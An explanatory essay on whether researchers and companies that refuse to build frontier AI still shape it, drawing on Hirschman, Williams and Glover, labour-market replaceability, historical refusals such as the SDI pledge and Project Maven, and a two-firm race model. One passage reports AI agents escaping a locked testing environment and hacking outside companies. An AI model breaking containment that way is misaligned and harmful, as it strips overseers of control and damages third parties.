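# Whether technologists can influence a dangerous technology they refuse to build or deploy

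## Abstaining from a technology and the kinds of influence that remain

Abstaining from a technology means deciding not to build it, or not to deploy an existing version, because of its dangers. Some nuclear physicists, genetic engineers and makers of facial recognition software have refused part of the work open to them. Some biologists now urge their colleagues never to create mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. In artificial intelligence (AI), people who build the most capable systems and believe those systems could kill everyone are now arguing about whether to abstain. Abstainers usually want to change how the technology develops, as well as avoid taking part in it, but it is not obvious that they can still do so after refusing to work on it.

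The difficulty is clearest at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, at one such company, Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger kept his job, but he was publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned and, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, given up his equity. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the situation a trap because everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but a company that stops alone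 gives the lead to whoever worries least.

Technologists who keep building a dangerous technology add to the danger, but if they stop, they may lose any say over it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith knowingly took on this dilemma when he joined Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, says that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that, and explains why he is taking the job.

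AI companies face this problem too. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. They said no single lab was in a position to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would do better if all held back.

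Both halves of the dilemma are predictions, though, and either may be wrong in a given case. One more researcher may add almost nothing to a project that employs thousands. A researcher who leaves may keep considerable influence, or may never have had much.

### Who makes frontier AI, and how

A frontier model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network text and other data with pieces missing, and adjusts the parameters until the network fills the gaps well. The missing pieces serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand and the developer can use as much as it can gather. Fine-tuning later adapts the model to particular tasks. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) say the method is powerful because of its scale, which was made possible by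 better hardware, a network design (the Transformer) that uses that hardware well, and far more data.

They also stress that a model's abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them. A developer often learns what a model can do only by building and testing it. Developers who refuse to build a model must therefore rely on a forecast of its abilities, without the test results they could use if they built it and then decided whether to release it.

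Bommasani and colleagues point out that building a model and deploying it are separate decisions. In 2021 they could fairly say that a model's direct effect on society came through deployment, but that is less true now. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and no customer was using them.

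The skill, chips and money needed to build a state-of-the-art AI model are scarce. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI relayed in early 2025 one technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make such a model, though he allowed that the number had grown since. *Researchers United?* also describes clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, training runs that cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and pay of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers. The guess is hearsay and the prices are out of date. The important point for abstention is that researchers have the skill while executives control the budget.

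Each group therefore has some leverage, meaning influence that comes from being able to grant or refuse something others need. The researchers' leverage may be shrinking. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, though writing code is only one part of research. A few American companies don't control all AI models, either. Axios reports that open-weight models from China, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are closing the gap, and no company can switch those off.

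### Four forms of abstention and four kinds of abstainer

People and companies can abstain at several points. A graduate may turn down a job, or a company may decline to enter the field. Others take part and then leave. A company may also stop a project already under way, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused its model training because of the hacking incident. Or a developer may build a system and not release it. This is a form of withholding, which means keeping back a result, design or finished system that one already has. Anthropic was withholding its model Claude Mythos when it announced in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

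The forms of abstention differ in what the abstainer keeps. People who never start have their arguments and perhaps a reputation, but little else that a developer needs. People who leave a company take with them know-how and first-hand knowledge of how the company behaves, but that knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave. A company that stops development still has its chips and staff, so it can start again, and its rivals know this. A company that withholds a model from the public has all of this plus the model, which it may keep using internally.

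Technologists can leave a company and keep building the same technology. Eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which helped lay the foundation for modern computing. People who had quit OpenAI co-founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, another AI company. Brookings reasonably presents such departures as a sign of how much power technical staff have, since the departures changed who owned the technology and put pressure on the firms left behind. But the founders were not abstaining, because they continued to build the technology elsewhere.

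The abstainer may be a person, a team, a company or a whole field. Size matters mainly because it affects how much of the declined work others do instead. When one worried researcher resigns, someone else takes the job, often with similar ideas. A whole team is harder to replace at short notice, because the doctorates that AI companies look for take years to earn. When a company stops, its competitors can carry on and hire its restless staff.

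Others already in a field can replace those who abstain, unless the entire field abstains and only newcomers are left to do so. But no one can order a whole field to abstain, so somebody has to get its members to agree and keep them in agreement. A single company or country that stays outside may be enough to undo the arrangement.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for what dissatisfied people can do about an organisation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (speaking up to change things). The idea grew out of the puzzle of why nobody clamoured for reform of the Nigerian railways despite their poor service. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the most disgruntled freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard from them. Lowenstein sees the same logic in Cuba, where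 the government tolerated some emigration because it weakened the potential for unrest.

Easy exit can weaken voice, because the most dissatisfied people leave and the organisation loses its critics. But Hirschman also argued that voice needs the possibility of exit. A manager can ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go, whereas business partners listen to each other partly because either could leave, even if neither ever mentions it.

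Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from place to place. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model (2021)* presents the two as rival hypotheses about users of declining public health services. One is that people speak up less when they have more alternatives, and the other is that they speak up less when they have none. The paper also predicts that loyalty, the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, will alter the balance.

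In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and he was reinstated without anyone having to carry out the threat. This is good evidence that threatening to leave can give employees' objections more force. But the dispute wasn't about refusing to work on a dangerous technology, so it is poor evidence that such threats will work for objections about safety. The railway problem could also arise in AI companies, because if the most worried researchers are always the first to resign, each resignation leaves behind a workforce less inclined to object.

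Staying at a company can also discourage people from speaking out. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the talent in AI safety, and he lists groupthink and a reluctance to criticize the company among the costs. Before he joined, he negotiated what he could say publicly. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

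A Nigerian freight customer who switches from rail to truck gets the goods delivered and can forget about the railway. But AI researchers who resign from a frontier developer still have to live with whatever it builds, so they have strong reason to keep arguing from outside. Their exit may therefore lead to more voice, now addressed to the public and to governments.

### A test for influence

Influence is a change in a technology's pace, design, ownership or rules that would not have happened without the person or group in question. Measuring it means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened anyway. When someone abstains, that comparison has to include the work done by whoever replaces them. If an engineer resigns and the successor does nine tenths of the same work, the project loses only a tenth of one engineer's work. If a company drops a system and a rival finishes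 an equivalent six months after the company would have, the company has only delayed the technology by six months, though that delay may be well worth having.

The announcement about Claude Mythos shows how hard it is to credit influence to abstention. According to Axios, it jolted the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper to the industry, which looks like a change in the rules. But Anthropic had both withheld the model and told the world what it could do. The disclosure might have had the same effect if the model had gone on sale that morning, so withholding it accounts for at most part of that effect. Anthropic also had to build the model before it could disclose anything about it.

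The 1,200 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are a means of influence, but the publicity they bring counts as influence only if it leads a government or company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

The same test should apply to builders. Carlsmith applies it by imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the one without it. He thinks a frontier company can take useful actions that others cannot, and that these outweigh Anthropic's marginal part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also separates the company's effect from his own, since a safety researcher might do good inside a company that does harm overall. Individual and collective effects can also differ among people who abstain. One engineer's refusal may change nothing, even though the project would end if every engineer in that position refused.

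Much of the argument about AI comes down to competing guesses about situations nobody can observe, such as a world without Anthropic. Older technologies are useful because historians can often check what the abstainers' rivals were actually doing at the time.

The test does not apply to every reason for refusing. Some people decline to build a technology because they think taking part is wrong whatever anyone else does, and showing that their refusal made no difference does not rebut that reason.

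### Three positions

People who agree that the danger is real still disagree about where to stand.

Some technologists build a dangerous technology in order to influence how it develops. They argue that if others will develop it regardless, careful people should be among the leaders, where they can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support suitable regulation. Anthropic calls its own version of this strategy a "calculated bet".

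Others abstain and prefer to oppose the technology from outside the companies, because they think the central task is to restrain frontier development everywhere and they expect the companies to resist. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, so people can share the opposition without abstaining.

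Still others stay on stated conditions. 80,000 Hours' careers article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* tells readers that such a job may be their best option or may be extremely harmful, and advises them to be willing to leave if they come to think it harmful. Carlsmith says he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wants to do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, has given a condition for a whole company, saying he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish and whether other companies would stop too or dismiss it and carry on.

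## What refusing one's own labour takes away from a project

Technologists who turn down dangerous work often hear that someone else will do it anyway. If that is true, refusing changes only who does the work. Two British philosophers gave this objection its best-known form in the 1970s, with research on chemical and biological weapons in mind.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the research will continue and the job will go to someone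 likely to pursue it with more zeal. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly because that zeal alarms him.

The older man therefore claims that George's refusal would be harmful as well as useless, because the research would go faster without him. Some people who join AI companies to make them safer reason similarly.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and Williams thinks they must tell George to take the job. He considers two ways they might avoid this answer and finds both weak. They could count the misery George would feel in the job, but if taking it is right, his guilt is irrational from their point of view, and they can't consistently give it much weight. They could also point to the example he would set by refusing, but George is too obscure to set one, and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

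Williams's own objection is about responsibility. A utilitarian holds people responsible for whatever they could have prevented, including what others do after they refuse. Williams tests this on a second case, in which soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one. If Jim refuses, the deaths may be an outcome of his refusal, but he has not made the soldiers shoot, since they have their own intentions. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that without this idea a theory cannot make sense of integrity.

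George may be justified in refusing, but his refusal gives him no influence, since the zealous rival still gets the job. Williams admits that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict people's choices. A real George could turn the job down and then campaign against the laboratory.

### Glover's side effects

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines what refusing can achieve. Glover judges acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's course notes on his argument, *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He also rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says a fair version of the question has to describe the whole situation, asking what would happen if every qualified biologist took a weapons job that an equally qualified person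 would otherwise take. In that case, the weapons research would go ahead just the same.

But Glover thinks that refusing weapons work has effects even if someone else does it. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, whereas accepting makes it slightly more so. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist could instead take the job and work as slowly as possible, but this would require constant deceit, which Glover doubts people can keep to one part of their lives.

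Small effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. A minor party that gains some votes looks more electable and so gains more. Refusals might spread in the same way, though he concedes that it is usually impossible to say where a spiral starts or how quickly it grows.

Glover also argues that effects too small to notice still count. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is answerable for a fraction of it. He contrasts this with an election, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. Labour on a large project is usually more like the beans. One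 of a thousand engineers contributes roughly a thousandth of the work, unless the team is so small that it can't function without that person.

Glover accepts that side effects do not always favour refusal. A scientist with little standing, a large family and hardly any chance of other work might do best to take the weapons job, and George is very nearly in that situation. In reply to Williams, Glover says that people who keep their hands clean when others suffer for it may be giving their own purity too much weight. But he grants that acts of conscience can have large effects by example, as Solzhenitsyn's did in the Soviet Union.

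### How much labour the market replaces

Neither philosopher asks how often someone else takes the job a person refuses. Economists can estimate this roughly, and they usually find that it happens some of the time, but not always.

Suppose a field employs L workers and W of them refuse to continue. To fill the gap, employers raise pay by some fraction, p. The higher pay attracts other workers. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%, so about s × p × L new workers arrive. The higher pay also persuades employers to do without some posts. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the number of posts falls when pay rises by 1%, so employers give up about d × p × L posts. Pay settles when the new workers and the abandoned posts together account for everyone who left:

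W = (s × p × L) + (d × p × L)

The abandoned posts are the labour that the field really loses. Dividing them by W gives the share of the withdrawn labour that nobody replaces:

share lost = d / (d + s)

The table shows what happens when 100 people withdraw from a field of 1,000.

| Elasticity of demand (d) | Elasticity of supply (s) | Workers replaced | Workers lost | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
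| 1 | 3 | 75 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 71 | 29 | 29% |

In the first case, plenty of people elsewhere have the right skills and will move for slightly better pay, so the field loses only 25 workers. In the second case, the refusers are scarce specialists, so even an 8% pay rise brings in only 20 replacements and the field loses 80 workers.

But the second case probably overstates the specialists' influence. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, which applies the same model to people entering a field, notes that employers who need very specialised skills also tend to be less sensitive to pay, because they can't easily do without those skills. Scarcity then lowers d as well as s. In the third row, employers will pay almost anything, and they lose only 29 workers out of 100, although their payroll rises by about a quarter. Frontier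 developers that pay $5 million a year for a standout researcher may be closer to the third row than to the second, in which case refusal would cost them a lot of money but remove rather little labour.

The formula also describes a whole field better than a single company. In a large, competitive labour market, a company can hire at the going rate, so it may soon replace anyone who refuses by drawing workers from other employers. Similarly, if a laboratory has 50 funded places and 200 qualified applicants, it can still fill all 50 when one applicant refuses.

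At the opposite extreme, some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire every qualified person they can find, as Ben Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody else's place, so someone who declines leaves it one full worker short. AI companies may hire their best researchers this way and their junior engineers through the ordinary job market, in which case the formula would apply only to the engineers.

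Nobody has good figures for d and s in AI research, and estimates for ordinary jobs vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how readily nurses move to an individual hospital when it raises pay. One put s, the elasticity of supply, between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. If d were 1, the withdrawal of 100 nurses could leave the hospital with between 21 and 91 fewer nurses.

### Quality, delay and attitudes to risk

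The formula treats workers as interchangeable, but a replacement may be worse or better at the job. It also describes the effect of a refusal once the labour market has adjusted, which can take a long time when the work is unusual.

Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used 34,000 unexpected deaths to measure what German firms lose when a worker suddenly disappears. Unlike most resignations, such deaths are unlikely to result from trouble at the firm. The surviving colleagues' pay rose on average and they became more likely to stay, whereas a death should hardly affect them if firms could instantly hire a replacement from outside. Colleagues in the same occupation gained, but when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, pay fell for colleagues in other occupations, presumably because their work was worth less without the specialist. Replacing a worker cost more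 where skills were specialised and few people nearby had them.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), an earlier account of the research, explains that new hires need time to build the skills of longer-serving colleagues, and suggests that the findings could plausibly extend to people who quit. That extension makes sense for lost skills, but people who quit can hand over their work first or take what they know to a competitor.

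Delay matters more in a race than in a steady business, since three lost months could decide who finishes first. It matters less if the employer can do the work with fewer people. The formula counts workers, but a developer whose model writes most of its code may be able to lose some engineers and still get nearly as much done.

A company can also lose its critics through resignations, much as Hirschman's railways lost theirs to the truckers. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about what they are building, and half of those 200 quit. In the first case in the table, the company hires 75 replacements. If one in ten of the replacements is worried, the research staff shrinks by only 2.5%, but the worried share falls from 20% to 11%.

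### The dispute over quitting AI companies

Opponents of quitting AI companies give decisive weight to who replaces a worried researcher. They expect the replacement to be almost as competent and far less careful. If enough worried people had left years ago, they argue, dangerous systems would have arrived perhaps a year later, at companies less inclined to disclose accidents or ask for regulation. They also doubt that anyone can work on safety without improving AI in general, because alignment methods depend on how the most capable models behave, and useful methods tend to make models better products. Some would rather have worried employees stay until many of them can demand a pause together.

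80,000 Hours made a modest version of this case in 2023. It thought most employees could not sway many specific decisions unless they were very senior, but that a good employee could become part of the organisation's conscience. It added that criticism carries more weight from someone who is good at the job.

People who favour quitting reply that staying should be compared with what a researcher could do with the same effort elsewhere, in policy, independent safety research or public opposition. They also dispute how much good safety staff do inside the companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was developed to make models behave as people wanted, but it also turned chatbots into a mass-market product. On this view, safety work inside a company mostly helps the company keep scaling up, at a pace set by commercial pressure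 and the most reckless competitor. 80,000 Hours also reports a warning from some experts that employees can come to think safety matters less because their colleagues do, without hearing a good argument for it.

The effect of resigning depends largely on the job. When an engineer who makes large training runs more efficient resigns, the project loses some speed, and the company loses a worried employee whose objections may never have had much effect. 80,000 Hours advised people in 2023 not to take such jobs unless they felt very confident that the company was a force for good. The case for staying is much stronger for someone who can stop a dangerous release and whose successor probably wouldn't. An employee may also be able to refuse particular tasks and keep the job.

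Publicity also affects the calculation, because the formula assumes that one person's refusal doesn't change anyone else's willingness to do the work. Glover's point about respectability suggests that this is often false. If 100 public resignations persuade another 50 people to stay out of the field, 150 workers have withdrawn, and the loss in the first case rises from 25 to about 38. The 100 would have to give their reasons publicly. Joseph Rotblat could not have had such an effect when he left the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944, because he did not explain himself in public at the time.

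### The pledge against missile-defence money

American academics tried refusing in large numbers in 1985. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to build a shield against nuclear missiles, and it offered universities research money. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois drew up a pledge neither to seek nor to accept this money. The signatories called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and said that a shield reliable enough to protect the American population was not technically feasible. The pledge bound each signatory regardless of how many others signed. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

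The SDI's office for university research carried on. Its director, James Ionson, said he had far more proposals from academics than he could fund, so other applicants took the grants that the signatories declined. Only a few per cent of the SDI budget passed through his office, and weapons laboratories and defence contractors did most of the work. Refusing one's labour takes least from a project when, as here, the budget fixes the number of grants and more people apply than it can support. Many signatories might never have applied for the money, in which case their refusal took no labour away.

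The signatories also aimed to deny the programme prestige. Their pledge stated that taking the money would lend it their universities' names just as it was seeking prestigious institutions to win support in Congress. Ionson had all but confirmed this when he told a reporter that his office was trying to sell something to Congress, and that being able to name a researcher at MIT would give it something real to sell. The physicists could withhold their reputations, which other applicants could not easily replace.

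In 1986 Congress cut the administration's request for the SDI by about a third. The pledge helped the programme's opponents argue that experts did not believe in it. But members of Congress were also worried about the budget deficit and arms-control treaties, so we can only guess how much the pledge contributed to the cut.

The United States spent about $30 billion on the SDI before the Clinton administration dropped the plan for a space-based shield in 1993. Technical difficulties and the end of the Soviet Union explain that decision much better than a shortage of physicists. Work on missile defence continued under a new name, and the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national shield, later called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space.

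### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping. Google employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asking him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 3,100 had signed by early April. More than 4,000 eventually did, and about a dozen people resigned.

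Google conceded much of this. In June 2018 it told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract even without the principles.

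Few of the signatories worked on Maven, so they withheld little labour from it. Their leverage came from the rest of Google's business, which needed thousands of engineers who could easily find work elsewhere. Managers had told employees the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaked emails showed that some managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year, but even that was small for Google and hardly worth a long fight with its staff.

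The Pentagon found other suppliers. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence customers, had taken over Google's work on Maven. Palantir later built Maven's main software system. The Pentagon gave it a $480 million contract for the system in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. The revolt may have delayed Maven, but it did not stop the project from growing. It did help move the work from Google to Palantir, which had far less internal opposition to military projects.

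The effects lasted longer inside Google, though they faded. In December 2022 the company won a place, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, a much harsher response than it had given the Maven protesters. In February 2025, after more than six years, Google removed the promise not to build weapons from its AI principles, along with the one on surveillance. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead.

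## How rivals respond when a company stays out or stops

Palantir could take over Project Maven because the Pentagon still wanted the work done. A company that stopped building frontier AI would not leave a project for its rivals to take over, since they already develop models of their own. But its exit might change how far they want to develop them. With one fewer competitor, they could be more careful, or they might see a chance to win its customers and continue development.

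### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace of AI development might be good for society but would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might be better than humans at everything within a year or two, and wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator pointed out that he could slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The remaining competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was very confident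 they could work that out.

In another session, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this next to Amodei's "I would prefer that", which makes the two men seem to agree about a pause. Amodei was agreeing that a slower pace would be better.

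Both men made their own restraint depend on other people's. A chief executive risks very little by making a remark at a conference, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do if its rivals did hold back. Neither man said how the other companies would react if one stopped without waiting for an agreement, which a company needs to know if it is considering abstaining.

### A race between two firms

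Fudenberg and Koh try to work out how a rival would react from the firms' incentives. They imagine two identical firms that advance a technology at the same constant speed. Each firm decides only when to stop, and it can never restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does.

While either firm is advancing its technology, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is, not the follower's. Because the risk comes from developing the technology, once both firms stop, they face no further danger and keep earning from what they have built.

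Once a firm's rival has stopped, advancing a little further raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. If another month would add 3% to those profits, the firm should continue if the chance of disaster that month is 2% but stop if it is 4%. It therefore stops when the percentage gain from advancing falls to the disaster rate. This firm counts only its own lost profits, so a company that also cared about everyone else's lives would stop sooner.

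Fudenberg and Koh prove that when both firms are still racing, neither will go beyond a certain ceiling, provided that each sees at once when the other stops and both know that they are rational. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same point. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see it stop and will no longer gain enough from going on alone to justify the risk. A firm that stops below the ceiling lacks this assurance, because its rival would still profit by advancing.

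However the race goes, the leader gets at least as far as a firm would if its rival had made no progress.

### The score contest

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the score contest, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows at the rate β as the firm's own technology advances, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead increases the firm's share. The proportional gain from advancing works out as:

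gain = β + γ × (rival's share)

The rival's share is one half when the firms are tied. When the firm leads by a distance d, the rival's share is 1/(1 + e^(γd)), which shrinks as the lead grows. The disaster rate grows exponentially from λ₀, reaching λ₀ × e^(κt) at level t.

If β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, two firms that are level each gain 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 from advancing. The disaster rate reaches 0.8 when 0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so e^(0.4t) = 4. Competition can therefore push the technology no further than t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.47.

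If the rival never entered, it stays at level 0 and the firm's lead is simply t. The firm stops when

0.3 + 1/(1 + e^t) = 0.2 × e^(0.4t)

This has no tidy solution, but trying values gives about 1.91, where both sides equal 0.43. If the rival instead quits at level 2, the lead is t − 2, and the firm stops when

0.3 + 1/(1 + e^(t−2)) = 0.2 × e^(0.4t)

Both sides then equal 0.61 at about 2.79. Like the rest of the table, 1.91 and 2.79 are calculated from the paper's formula. The table's last column is the disaster rate added up over the whole advance.

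| What the rival does | Rival's share at the end | Level at which the advance ends | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alongside | 50% | 3.47 | 78% |
| Quits at level 2 | 31% | 2.79 | 64% |
| Never enters | 13% | 1.91 | 44% |
| Joins a binding agreement to stop together | 50% | 1.01 | 22% |

The last row shows what the two firms would choose if they could commit to stopping together. Neither could then take any share from the other, so the only gain from continuing would be the prize's growth of 0.3, and they would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3.

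Abstaining early therefore removes much of the advance that rivalry causes, and leaves the part that is profitable for one firm alone. In this example it leaves slightly more, because a firm that never enters still begins with half the prize, and the other firm advances from 1.01 to 1.91 to take most of that half. If the abstainer had no business to lose, the remaining firm would stop at 1.01.

The later a company quits, the less it affects its rival. By the same calculation, if it quits at level 3, its rival stops at 3.26, just short of the ceiling. Abstention also matters more when competition is fiercer. If γ is 2, the ceiling rises to 4.68, but a firm whose rival never entered stops at 1.60, because by then it has little of the prize left to win.

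Even so, a firm that leaves early gives up profit. Fudenberg and Koh find that when γ is moderate, a firm that stops first and knows how its rival will respond earns the most by waiting for the ceiling. A firm that abstains at level 0 or 2 must therefore have reasons other than profit.

Nobody has measured β, γ or κ for AI, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The order of the rows is more informative. When a rival leaves, the remaining firm has less to gain from advancing but faces the same disaster rate, so it stops sooner.

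### Stops that rivals see late

An AI company can't immediately tell whether a rival has stopped training its next model. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having the news arrive after a random delay. During the delay the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

If two firms learn of each other's actions after a long enough delay, they can race until disaster even though both would prefer to stop together. This is one possible equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, and there are others in which they stop. With a shorter delay the race always ends, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the ceiling while they wait.

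In one numerical example, an endless race is possible only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, even though disaster would strike after one unit on average. Racing is worth so little in this example that a firm will stop even though its rival may not notice in time. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to stopping if the technology were less dangerous or the firms less patient.

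Tools for checking on rivals would shorten the delay. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition asked for technical and governance tools for pacing development. But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. They might still want the tools to carry one out later.

### Rivals who may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next consider distrust, which does more damage. They suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever the danger. A rational firm must then decide whether stopping is worthwhile when its rival might keep racing.

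The result depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's formulas, using its example with an average news delay of two units.

- **Low trust, below about 9%.** Every equilibrium is a race to disaster, since a firm that stops will probably get nothing in return.
- **Medium trust, from about 9% to 17%.** Rational firms may all stop at once or may never stop. Each will stop if it expects the other to do so at the same moment, but neither will go first.
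- **High trust, above about 17%.** Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise hold out. At 50% trust, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is so great. If a unit of time is a year, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a year's current profit, while a safe joint stop is worth 10 times that profit, so a small chance of ending the race is worth a lot. If the disaster rate were lower, firms would need more trust before they stopped.

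Slightly better monitoring can also make matters worse when companies barely trust each other. At about 8% trust, two firms can stop simultaneously if news of a stop takes more than roughly 2.3 time units to arrive. If it arrives faster, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither does. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

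An abstainer can do the most good when its rival is rational and is racing only because it doubts that anyone else will stop. Once the technology is past the ceiling, that rival will stop as soon as it learns that the abstainer has left. A rival that would never stop will not respond. In practice, a rational company may behave like this second kind of rival because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, so evidence about the danger might do more to stop it than another company's exit would.

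Rivals also have to believe that the exit is permanent. Critics have proposed that a frontier developer shut down, which would come closer to the irreversible stop in the model than pausing training would. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat of resuming could keep both firms stopped at an early level, but it could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling.

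### Danger that remains after everyone stops

The original model's assumption that stopping ends the danger is optimistic, because a powerful AI system might remain dangerous for as long as it exists. In that case, a firm that stops still faces the existing risk, so it cares only about the risk that further advances would add.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a high but steady risk then cannot stop a race. A higher risk can prolong it, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. The new rule is for a firm to stop when its proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the risk, λ′ is the rate at which the risk is growing, and r is the firm's discount rate.

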